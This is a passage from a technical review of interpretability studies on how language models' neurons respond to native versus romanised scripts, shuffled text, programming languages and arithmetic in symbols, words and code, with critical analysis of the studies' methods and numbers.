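The overlap between the native and romanised sets was typically below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Even the two romanised versions, which differ only in diacritics, had limited overlap. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose to about 0.3 for neurons near layer 9 of 16, but stayed low in all layers for SAE features. The romanised sets had almost no overlap with the English set. Verma and colleagues infer that romanised text has its own internal representation, separate from both the native script and English.

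The typical overlap was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If each set had 100 neurons, two sets would share about 20 neurons in the smaller model and 40 in the larger one. Two random sets, each containing 1% of a model's neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.005. The paper's description of the sets as "near-disjoint" fits the smaller model better than the larger one.

### The comparison languages change too

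A neuron's LAPE score for Hindi also depends on its activity in the other languages, and romanisation changed the script of most of those too. Suppose a neuron detects Latin letters and is active on 60% of tokens in Latin-script text and 2% in other text. In the native versions, only English and Spanish use Latin letters, so the neuron's activity is spread over an effective 3.6 languages out of 11, and LAPE might select it as an English neuron. In the romanised versions, all 11 languages use Latin letters, so the effective number is 11 and LAPE would never select the neuron.

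Something like this seems to have happened in Verma and colleagues' study. They list "only-native" neurons for English, which LAPE selected from the native text but not from the romanised text. Romanisation doesn't change English text, so these neurons can't have stopped responding to it. LAPE must have dropped them because the other languages' activations changed, which also changed the cut-offs.

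The near-zero overlap with English is therefore weak evidence that models process romanised Hindi differently from English. Even if a model used the same Latin-letter neurons for both, LAPE would exclude them from the romanised Hindi set because they would be active in every language.

The low overlap between native and romanised Hindi is more informative, but it has a similar problem. A neuron that detects Devanagari can help distinguish native Hindi from most other languages, but it can't distinguish romanised Hindi from romanised Russian. A more direct test would select neurons using only native text, then measure how often those neurons are active on romanised Hindi.

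### Shuffling the words

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence while keeping the script unchanged. The sets were much more stable under this change, with an overlap of about 0.60 in the larger models. The overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and Russian. SAE features were less stable for several Latin-script languages, perhaps because these languages share letters and word pieces, so local word order helps to tell them apart.

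The researchers conclude that language-specific neurons depend more on tokens and spelling than on syntax. But LAPE, the method used to select these neurons, makes this result likely because its activity cut-off excludes most neurons that respond only to particular constructions, such as relative clauses.

The paper also doesn't specify how Chinese, Japanese and Thai text was divided into words. These languages are written without spaces between words, so a program that split text at spaces would leave most sentences unchanged, and the overlap would be high for that reason alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because Korean and Russian do use spaces and their sets were also very stable.

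### Which neurons carry information about language structure?

Some neurons did stay in the set when the script changed. To find out what they encode, Verma and colleagues used lang2vec, a database that describes each language's family, syntax and sounds as a list of numbers. For each neuron $n$ and each property $f$, they fitted a straight line across languages:

$$y_f^{(k)} = \beta_{n,f}\, x_n^{(k)} + \epsilon^{(k)}$$

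Here $x_n^{(k)}$ is the neuron's average activation in language $k$, and $y_f^{(k)}$ is the value of the property, such as whether the language is Slavic. They scored each line by $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, on languages left out of the fit.

The neurons that LAPE selected in both scripts had higher scores than those it selected in only one. This held for language family, syntax and sounds, for neurons and SAE features, and in both of the smaller models. The neurons that survived shuffling had also passed the LAPE test twice, but they scored no higher than those that did not survive, and SAE features that survived scored lower. This suggests that the neurons selected in both scripts did not score higher simply because they were more selective, which would make their activations better predictors of almost any difference between languages. They seem to respond to something more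 general than letters.

The scores are probably imprecise. If the probes used the same eleven languages as the romanisation experiment, each of the five rounds of testing covered only two or three languages. Language family is also confounded with script in this sample, because the two Slavic languages, Russian and Bulgarian, are the only ones written in Cyrillic.

### Removing the neurons

To test whether the models use these neurons, Verma and colleagues intervened on them in 100 sentences per language. For the shuffling experiment, they set the neurons' activations to zero. The table gives perplexity after the ablation divided by perplexity before it. As a control, they ablated the same number of random neurons.

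| Model | Language | Order-invariant neurons | Random control | Order-sensitive neurons | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 2.79 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Chinese | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hindi | 4.35 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
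| Llama-3-8B | Chinese | 1.24 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

"Order-invariant" neurons are those that LAPE selected from both normal and shuffled text, and "order-sensitive" neurons are those it selected only from normal text. Zeroing the order-invariant neurons did far more damage in Hindi, but had small effects in English. It also made the models mix scripts within a word, as when the Hindi word for "tenants" came out with Latin letters in the middle. Random ablations did not cause this mixing, so the neurons seem to help the model write consistently in one script.

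For the romanisation experiment, the researchers replaced activations with averages from another language, using Hindi averages on English text and English averages on Hindi text:

| Model | Language of the text | Neurons selected in both scripts | Native-only neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B | English | 0.95 | 0.82 |
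| Llama-3-8B | Hindi | 1.06 | 7.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | English | 0.90 | 5.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Hindi | 2.23 | 0.68 |

Random controls in the two Llama models stayed between 0.95 and 1.00. Verma and colleagues found that the model had often switched from Hindi to English, which it predicts more easily, and they explain the ratio of 0.31 by this rather than by an improvement in Hindi. This explanation works only if they measured perplexity on text the model generated, since a switch to English would raise perplexity on a fixed Hindi sentence. In Llama-3-8B the same intervention gave a ratio of 7.74, which they attribute to switches into other languages, such as Bengali.

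The paper's summary that "causal importance aligns with invariance to surface perturbations" fits the shuffling experiment but not the romanisation experiment. In the latter, the neurons that survived the change of script had small effects in the Llama models, and the native-only neurons mostly had large ones. The paper's appendix contradicts the summary and concludes that neurons tied to script matter most. The two experiments are consistent if the important neurons are those that respond to script, because shuffling leaves the script unchanged and romanisation replaces it.

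Another possibility is that the larger set of neurons had the larger effect each time. If two sets of 100 neurons have an overlap of 0.60, then 75 neurons are order-invariant and only 25 are order-sensitive. With an overlap of 0.11, as between scripts in Llama-3.2-1B, about 20 neurons are also selected after romanisation and 80 are native-only. The random controls match the number of neurons in each set, but they don't show the effect of ablating equal numbers of both kinds.

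The perplexities also look unusual. For English in Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the order-invariant neurons raised perplexity by 272 and multiplied it by 1.116, which implies a starting value of about 2,350. Language models normally have perplexities in the tens or lower on English prose, so something about the measurement was probably non-standard. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing random neurons multiplied perplexity by anywhere from 0.15 to 3.15, which makes that model's results hard to interpret. The script mixing in the generated text is better evidence than the exact ratios.

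### Tokens and rarity

Romanised Hindi is split into different tokens from Hindi in Devanagari, and it probably appears far less often in the training data. Either difference could produce separate sets of neurons even if the script itself had no effect.

Verma and colleagues argue that different tokens would mainly affect the early layers, whereas the sets stay separate throughout the model. To test for rarity, they measured how well the models translate native and romanised text into English, using BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a translation with that of a reference:

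| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, native | Llama-3.2-1B, romanised | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Urdu | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Korean | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

They point out that Llama-3-8B handles romanised text much better than the smaller model, yet its overlap is still only about 0.25. This is a good argument for Russian, which the model translates almost as well from romanised text as from native text. The argument is much weaker for Japanese, Korean and Urdu, because the model still seems barely able to handle them in romanised form. The overlap is also more than twice as high in Llama-3-8B as in the smaller model, as one would expect if unfamiliarity with romanised text were part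 of the cause.

Newer models still have trouble writing romanised text. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-35B fails to write romanised Telugu or Kannada, it either answers in English or repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. The paper attributes this to a lack of romanised training text in these languages.

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without losing information, so researchers can change the script and still have natural text. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the SAE features active on 30 Serbian sentences in each script. Across five Gemma models, the features for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The same-sentence overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

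*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a larger study with 300 sentences, found a feature overlap between the two scripts of 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma, changing the script altered the features less than paraphrasing an English sentence, which gave an overlap of 0.63. Differences in the number of tokens explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between sentences. More importantly, the features overlapped even though the two scripts share almost no tokens, so different tokens don't by themselves force a model to use different features.

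Even in Serbian, a script's rarity may affect whether features respond to it. Karne examined features that were active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence and whose labels described the sentence's content. At layer 16, these features failed to respond to the Serbian version about 21% of the time in both scripts. At layer 53, they failed to respond 35% of the time in Cyrillic and 26% in Latin. Karne suggests that the scripts differ at this layer because Serbian Cyrillic is scarcer in training text.

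### Separate sets or separate processing?

Karne's results don't directly contradict those of Verma and colleagues, because Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only the neurons selected by LAPE, which leaves out neurons that are active in many languages. The neurons selected for native-script and romanised Hindi could therefore be entirely different even if all the other neurons responded identically to both. The overlap results show only that the most specialised neurons differ, which is a weaker claim than Verma and colleagues' conclusion that models process different scripts through "disjoint subspaces".

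Activation patching suggests that the two scripts of a language share much of the model's processing. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, gave Gemma-2-9B-it a prompt to translate a Malayalam word into Italian. They replaced the activations at that word with activations from a prompt containing the Hindi for a different word, such as "elephant". When they did this in the early or middle layers, the model tended to output the Italian for "elephant". The probabilities were almost the same whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or Latin letters, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) below 0.01. The model therefore seems to represent the meaning of simple words similarly in both scripts, though the experiment didn't test longer or more complicated text.

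Saji and colleagues also decoded the model's intermediate layers into tokens. When a model was about to write a word in a non-Latin script, pieces of its romanised form often appeared several layers before the end. They found this in six of the seven languages they measured, with Chinese as the exception. This suggests that models don't handle the two forms entirely separately.

The choice of script may come fairly late. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) found that the average residual-stream vectors for native and romanised sentences in Hindi and Arabic became easy to separate mainly in the later layers. Adding a single direction at each layer could switch the output script while mostly preserving the meaning. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output of five attention heads throughout generation switched romanised Hindi to Devanagari in all 70 test prompts, while replacing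 five random heads never did. Heads identified using Arabic could also switch the script of Russian. The researchers did not test MLP neurons, but they suggest that language-specific neurons may compute signals that these heads then use.

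## How do neurons respond to prose, code and mathematical notation?

English and Hindi differ in script and vocabulary, but a sentence in one usually has a close translation in the other. Python and mathematical notation have different grammars altogether, and it is less clear what a translation into them should look like. Yuan and Su built the TriForm benchmark to test whether models represent the same reasoning in similar ways across such different systems.

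### The TriForm benchmark

The benchmark's 18 concepts come from five domains: arithmetic (such as greatest common divisors), logic (modus ponens), relations (set intersection), causation (confounding variables) and space (mental rotation). Each concept has three instances with different numbers, entities or configurations. A program generates every instance in all six forms, for a total of 324 texts.

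Yuan and Su ran these texts through five base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. The share of coordinates above the 90th percentile of format entropy peaked at 19.5% to 23.3%, in these layers:

| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Depth of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 23 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 22 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 11 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 10 | 31% |

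"Middle layers" is a loose description of these positions, which range from just under a third to about three fifths of the way through the model.

These results are about the size of residual-stream coordinates at the last token, so they are hard to compare with LAPE's results for MLP neurons. One reason is that the model computes each MLP neuron afresh in one layer, whereas a coordinate carries over from layer to layer and each layer only adds to it. Many of the high-entropy coordinates in neighbouring layers are therefore probably the same ones, and a large contribution from an early layer could affect a coordinate's entropy for many layers afterwards. Yuan and Su's peak shows where the accumulated values are most similar in size across forms, but not which layers contain format-agnostic neurons.

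### What changes along with the form

Yuan and Su describe the six versions of each text as exactly equivalent in meaning, and say that each one contains both the reasoning and its conclusion. Their printed example of modus ponens doesn't quite fit this description. (They print it in every form except Chinese.)

| Form | Asserts the premise P | States the conclusion | Names the rule | Ends with |
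|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | Yes | No | Full stop |
| French | Yes | Yes | No | Full stop |
| Python | No | No | Yes, in the function's name | `None` |
| Notation | Yes | Yes | No | Q |
| Structured steps | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "MP" | Q |

The Python text defines a function but never calls it, so no inference takes place, and its last token is the value for the case where the inference fails. The English and Python texts therefore differ in form, content and last token, and a coordinate whose value differs between them could be responding to any of these.

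A closer Python equivalent might be:

```
rains = True
if rains:
    ground_wet = True
```

This version states the premise and reaches the conclusion. It would still end differently from the English, so averaging over all the tokens would also help.

The mismatches can bias the results in either direction. A coordinate that represents a completed inference would look format-specific, because the function doesn't complete an inference. A coordinate that responds to the letter Q would seem to be shared between notation and structured steps, even if it had nothing to do with logic.

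It is also unclear how the three instances of modus ponens differ in Python and notation, since neither printed version mentions rain or any other topic that could vary. If only the variable names differ, the averages for Python and notation come from less varied texts than the averages for prose.

In the paper's list of English examples, 10 of the 18 are questions or instructions without an answer, such as "What is 47 mod 7?". If the actual texts look like this, then at the last token the model is about to answer a question in some texts and start a new sentence in others. Some of the apparent response to a concept could then be a response to the question mark.

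### MLP neurons that prefer code

*Decodable But Not Detachable* measured the activations of MLP neurons in three instruction-tuned models on English, Spanish and Chinese text and a collection of basic Python problems. It averaged each neuron's absolute activation over all tokens in each category, and counted a neuron as strongly selective if one category made up more than 60% of the sum of the four averages.

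Unlike a percentile, this cut-off lets the number of selective neurons vary. They made up 1.14% of neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.65% in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.84% in Mistral-7B. In a comparison of four groups of academic subjects, all in English, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models met the cut-off. Strong selectivity therefore seems to depend much more on a text's form than on its subject. However, the method would miss many neurons that respond to narrow topics. A neuron that responded only to cell division would be inactive on most biology questions, and its low-level activity on everything else could dominate its average.

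The study then zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for each category. This raised the negative log probability per token in that category by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 more than zeroing random neurons did, and hardly changed it in the others. This is good evidence that the models rely on different neurons for different forms. The four sets of neurons also barely overlap, with Jaccard values below 0.003, compared with about 0.01 for two random sets of this size. But the low overlap is weak evidence about the models because it follows from the selection rule, under which a neuron with a large share in one category must have smaller shares in the others.

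Zeroing the code neurons also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell from 37.3% to 5.3%. Zeroing random neurons instead lowered it to 29.3%. Across the three models, accuracy was 16 to 24 percentage points lower after zeroing code neurons than after zeroing random ones. The paper concludes that mathematical reasoning relies on code neurons.

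Another explanation is that none of the four categories was mathematical text. A neuron that responds to digits or equals signs would be most active on the Python problems and would count as a code neuron, even if the model used it for calculations in any form. Zeroing the English and Chinese neurons in Llama-3.2-3B also lowered accuracy, by 13 and 10 points more, respectively, than zeroing random neurons did.

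*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests mathematics separately from code and prose. They score a neuron highly if its contribution reliably points in the same direction as the total output of its MLP block. They selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer for mathematics problems, Python tasks and Wikipedia text. The number of neurons in all three sets, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.085, so between 12 and 22 of every 100 neurons selected for one kind of text were also selected for both of the others. By chance there would be almost none. The same ratio was about three times as high for the output channels of attention blocks (0.264), so the MLP neurons are more specialised.

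To find out what the specialised neurons do, Wang and colleagues excluded those that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text, then zeroed the top 1% of the remaining MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B. The table shows how much perplexity increased.

| Neurons zeroed | Python tasks | Mathematics problems | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 77% | 24% | 3% |
| Mathematics | 25% | 129% | 3% |

Each set matters most for its own kind of text, has some effect on the other, and has almost none on Wikipedia. Code and mathematics evidently share some neurons, or depend on related ones, that ordinary prose doesn't need. But the connection looks weaker here than in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. Zeroing the Python neurons cut accuracy on Python tasks from 82% to 3%, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 94% to 85%. The dependence of mathematics on "code neurons" seems to vary with the model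 and with how researchers choose the neurons.

Some code neurons may be specific to a single construction. Wang and colleagues selected neurons using 1,000 Python statements containing comprehensions, compact expressions such as `[x*x for x in numbers]`. Suppressing ten of these neurons per layer reduced the number of solutions that used a comprehension from 55 to 16 on one set of programming tasks and from 36 to 14 on another. The researchers say the programs remained mostly correct, but the pass rates they report cover only the few solutions that still used comprehensions.

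Neither study holds content constant. A Python task differs from a Wikipedia article in both subject and format, so these neurons could be responding to programming as a subject. Arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison, because the same sum can be written in symbols, words or code.

### Neurons for individual programming languages

Comparing programming languages with one another removes some of this difference in subject. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* used LAPE for this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further, mostly on code. The texts were up to 50,000 files in each of C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, and the same number of English Wikipedia articles.

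Most of the language-specific neurons were in layers 0 to 4 of both models, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons that LAPE assigned to only one programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, just before the output, and Llama 3.1 had more of them there than CodeLlama.

Zeroing about 400 neurons selected for a language raised perplexity mainly in that language. In Llama 3.1, the gap between the increase in that language and the increase in others usually grew as the researchers zeroed more neurons. The gap stayed small for C#, Java, C++ and HTML, so the researchers found few neurons with LAPE that were specific to any of these languages. C# and Java were also among the languages whose representations best matched those of equivalent code in other languages, which suggests that the model processes them largely with neurons it also uses for other languages. The explanation may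 be different for HTML, since HTML files often contain JavaScript and English text.

In CodeLlama, the effects were small for every programming language, and only English had neurons with a clearly specific effect. The researchers suspect that CodeLlama's heavy training on code led the programming languages to share more neurons.

LAPE finds few neurons for English when it compares natural languages, but English had clear neurons here, probably because it was the only prose in the comparison. A neuron that was active on prose in any language and inactive on code would count as English-specific, so some of these "English neurons" may respond to prose in general.

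*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* is more critical of LAPE. It tested neurons for C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript by having models write programs, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed all its tests. Zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected for Java in Llama-3.1-8B slightly raised the share of Java problems solved, from 49.4% to 51.5%. Zeroing those selected for Python reduced the share of Python problems solved from 46.3% to 42.8%, but reduced the share for JavaScript much more, from 40.9% to 26.0%.

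The two studies used the same Llama model, so the difference probably comes partly from the tests. Perplexity averages over every token, whereas a single wrong token can make a program fail, so pass rates are a stricter and noisier test.

The study's own score also takes the gradient of the loss into account. A unit is specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other, and if it ranks in the top 1%. These units had much larger effects in Llama-3.1-8B:

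| Language | Units zeroed | Solved before | Solved after | After zeroing random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9% | 23.2% | 40.2% |

Zeroing 315 Go units nearly eliminated the model's ability to write working Go, while its scores in Java, Python and JavaScript changed by about three points or less. The Python units were much less specific, since zeroing them also cut the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%. So a unit can score much higher for one language than for any other and still belong to a set that another language needs. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model that specialises in code, zeroing the Python units barely affected JavaScript.

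(These units are not all neurons in the strict sense. The percentages in the paper imply a total of about 1.37 million in Llama-3.1-8B, three times its number of MLP neurons, and the method also covers attention blocks.)

The study also found 12,087 "language-agnostic" units with high scores in all five languages. Llama-3.1-8B solved no problems when these units were zeroed, but solved 8% to 21% when the same number of random units were zeroed. The study didn't test whether the model could still write English, so these units may be necessary for producing any text at all. In that case, the failures would be weak evidence of a shared representation of programming.

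### Do the studies agree about the layers?

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* also looked for layers that represent programs similarly regardless of programming language. It averaged each program's activations over all its tokens, then compared the averages for programs that solve the same problem in different languages. They were most consistently similar in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. A linear probe for each token's grammatical role was least accurate within the same ranges, at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen.

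The study also used the vectors to detect pairs of programs that do the same thing, because high similarity alone could mean that the vectors for all programs look alike in these layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, detection worked best at layer 9, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.82, compared with 0.68 for asking the model directly. The vectors in these layers must therefore carry information about what a program does.

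Llama-3.1-8B appears in several of these studies, so their results can be put side by side:

| Finding in Llama-3.1-8B | What was measured | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Most high-entropy units across six forms | Residual-stream coordinates | 10 |
| Most similar representations across programming languages | Whole activation vectors | 8–15 |
| Most neurons specific to one or more programming languages | MLP neurons | 0–4, then 18–22 |
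| Most neurons exclusive to one programming language | MLP neurons | 29–31 |

The first two results agree closely, although they come from different texts and different measures. The results for the Qwen models also agree. Their high-entropy coordinates peak 54% and 61% of the way through the layers, and the shared layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B run from 48% to 67%. In both studies, the most general layers come later in Qwen than in Llama. The neuron counts are consistent with this, because the language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are concentrated before and after layers 8 to 15.

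Studies agree less about the early layers. Gurgurov and colleagues found few neurons specific to natural languages in the first half of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas layers 0 to 4 contain many specific to programming languages. *Decodable But Not Detachable* found code neurons spread fairly evenly over the layers of its three models, while Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated near the end. That study compared Python with natural languages, so a neuron that responded to every programming language could count as a code neuron. LAPE, applied to 11 programming languages, would exclude such a neuron. Models may well use neurons for code in general throughout their layers, and neurons that distinguish one programming language from another mainly near the input and the output.

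## Do the same neurons do arithmetic in symbols, words and code?

A sum has the same answer whether it is written as "226 + 68 =", as a story about cookies or as a line of Python, so arithmetic is a cleaner test of form-invariance than modus ponens, whose versions in TriForm differ in what they assert.

An early study, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023), gave GPT-J arithmetic questions that differed only in whether numbers were written as numerals ("11") or words ("eleven"). It ranked the 4,096 elements of one layer's MLP output by their effect on the answer. Half of the top 400 were the same for both formats, compared with about 10% for random rankings. The top elements for arithmetic and for looking up a number in the prompt overlapped by only 22% to 23%, so the shared elements don't simply respond to numbers. However,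 these are elements of the MLP's output, not individual neurons.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave models symbolic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each neuron's activation at the final token with its activation on a different problem and measured how far the answer shifted. Very few neurons in Llama-3-8B had a large effect. In the second half of the model, keeping 200 neurons per layer (about 1.5%) and setting the rest to their average activations preserved most of the model's performance.

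Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector promotes the tokens for numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder, or when the digits fit a pattern. No single neuron could pick out an answer such as 158, but each neuron whose pattern it fits gives it a small boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

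They labelled a neuron with a heuristic if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems that fit the heuristic's pattern. They labelled 91% of the top neurons this way. Zeroing all the neurons with a given label lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. The model could often still answer correctly because other heuristics supported the same number.

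Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to that operator. So even within one form, there is no single set of arithmetic neurons, and comparisons between forms have to treat each operator separately.

### Selecting neurons by their effect

Naganna and colleagues extended this work to symbolic expressions, word problems and Python code. They used Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models, which represent every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token. Every prompt stops just before the answer, so the model is about to write a number at the final position in all three forms.

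For each operator and form, they took 200 problems that the model solved correctly. They used half to rank neurons and half for testing. Division had fewer distinct answers, so they advise caution about its results. In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe could read the answer at the final token with more than 50% accuracy from layer 19 onwards in all three forms. They searched for neurons from layer 16 to the last layer.

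The ranking compares two problems in the same form with different answers, $r$ and $r'$. The researchers run the first problem but replace one neuron's activation with its value from the second. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of $r$ and $r'$ before the replacement, and $p^*$ and $q^*$ are their probabilities afterwards, the neuron's indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q^*}{q} + \frac{p}{p^*}\right) - 1$$

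Suppose the replacement raises the probability of $r'$ from 0.001 to 0.003 and lowers that of $r$ from 0.9 to 0.6. The two ratios are 3 and 1.5, so the indirect effect is 1.25. Because the formula uses relative changes, a tiny increase in the probability of an unlikely answer can count for more than a large decrease in the probability of a likely one.

An exact measurement requires a separate run for every neuron, and these layers contain about 229,000 neurons. Naganna and colleagues therefore start with attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a gradient:

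$$\mathrm{IE} \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the neuron's activations on the two problems, and $m$ is the quantity that the indirect effect measures. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation, which may be wrong for large changes. So the researchers use it only to choose 2,000 candidates per layer, then measure their effects exactly and keep the top 200.

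Unlike entropy-based selection, this procedure does not pick out neurons that are equally active on every problem, because they have $a' = a$ and so no indirect effect. But a neuron can rank highly in all three forms while responding to different sums in each, so overlap between the rankings is not enough to establish form-invariance.

### How many neurons do the forms share?

The Jaccard overlap between the three forms' lists of top neurons is highest when each list contains about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and falls as the lists get longer. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the forms share a compact core of important neurons, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one form. Noise could explain some of the decline, because 100 problems may not be enough to rank neurons with small effects reliably. Comparing rankings from two different sets of problems in the same form would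 show how much of it is noise.

For addition in Llama-3-8B, symbols, words and code share 784 top neurons across 16 layers. If these come from the top 200 in each layer for each form, as the method implies, they make up about a quarter of each form's 3,200 neurons, and the three-way Jaccard overlap is between 0.10 and 0.18. Three random selections of that size would share less than one neuron on average. Still, most of each form's top neurons are missing from the top list of at least one other form.

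### Do the shared neurons respond to the same patterns?

Naganna and colleagues labelled the shared neurons with heuristics separately in each form. A neuron can have several labels, so its labels in two forms can overlap without matching exactly. For example, a neuron might respond to the result's remainder and digit pattern in symbols, and to both of these and the result's range in code. The Jaccard overlap of its labels would then be two thirds.

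On average, 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same labels in all three forms, and the average overlap between pairs of forms was 0.75. The researchers also shuffled the labels among the neurons to estimate how much overlap would occur by chance. The pairwise overlaps they report for this test average 0.66 and are lower than the first set for some operators, which suggests that they calculated the two sets differently.

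| Operator | Exact match | Exact match by chance | Pairwise overlap | Pairwise overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Much of the pairwise overlap occurs because some labels are very common. For multiplication, the observed overlap is 0.76, but shuffled labels still overlap by 0.57. The exact matches are better evidence because they are at least about ten times as frequent as expected by chance.

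But even an exact match between labels doesn't show that a neuron responds the same way in different forms, because the labels are broad. A neuron that responded to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 400 to 430 in code would have the label "result range" in both. Labels can also differ when a neuron's activity barely changes, since a slight change can move it across the threshold for a label. A more direct test would correlate each neuron's activations on the same sums in different forms.

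### Keeping or removing the shared neurons

To test whether the shared neurons are enough for arithmetic, Naganna and colleagues set all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards to their average activations, leaving the attention heads and earlier layers unchanged. With about 100 to 500 neurons kept per layer, performance on addition and subtraction nearly matched the full model's. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more gradually. When they instead set only the shared neurons to their averages, performance fell quickly. Doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

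The researchers measure performance by dividing the logit of the correct answer (its score before conversion to a probability) by the highest logit of any token. They rescale this ratio so that 1 corresponds to the unmodified model and 0 to a model with every attention head and MLP neuron set to its average. Suppose the ratio is 1 for the unmodified model and 0.5 for the fully averaged one. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has 20, the ratio is 0.95 and the rescaled score is 0.9, although the model gives the wrong answer. Scores near 1 therefore show that the shared neurons preserve most of the support for the correct answer, but the model may still make more mistakes than the unmodified one.

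### Moving activations between forms

Models often solve a problem in one form but not in another. On the same 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B was correct 96.9% of the time in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. In the form it fails on, the model might use different neurons, or the same neurons with the wrong activations.

Naganna and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They took problems that the model solved as code or as word problems but got wrong in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Patching the top 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. For division, activations from word problems repaired about 90% of the errors, but the results from code were less consistent and got worse as the researchers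 patched more neurons. Patching the same number of random neurons repaired almost none of the errors.

They conclude that failures in one form come mainly from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. There is a simpler explanation for the repairs.

### Does the transfer carry the answer?

The successful and failed runs contain the same sum, so the transfer could work by copying the finished answer. A neuron's output vector is the same in every form, so copying its activation from a code run adds the same vector to the residual stream as the neuron added in that run. If the combined vectors favor the answer 294, the model may write 294 whether or not it normally uses these neurons to add numbers in symbols.

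Several results make this explanation plausible. The transfer covers every layer from 16 to the end, including those after layer 19, where the probe could already read the answer. Depending on the form, 75% to 81% of the heuristic labels on the shared addition neurons describe only the result, not the operands. Stolfo and colleagues also measured the effect of swapping in activations from another problem in GPT-J. Late MLP blocks at the final token accounted for 40.2% of the measured effect of all MLP blocks when the other problem had a different result, and 4.4% when it had different numbers but the same result. This suggests that those blocks mostly contribute information about the result.

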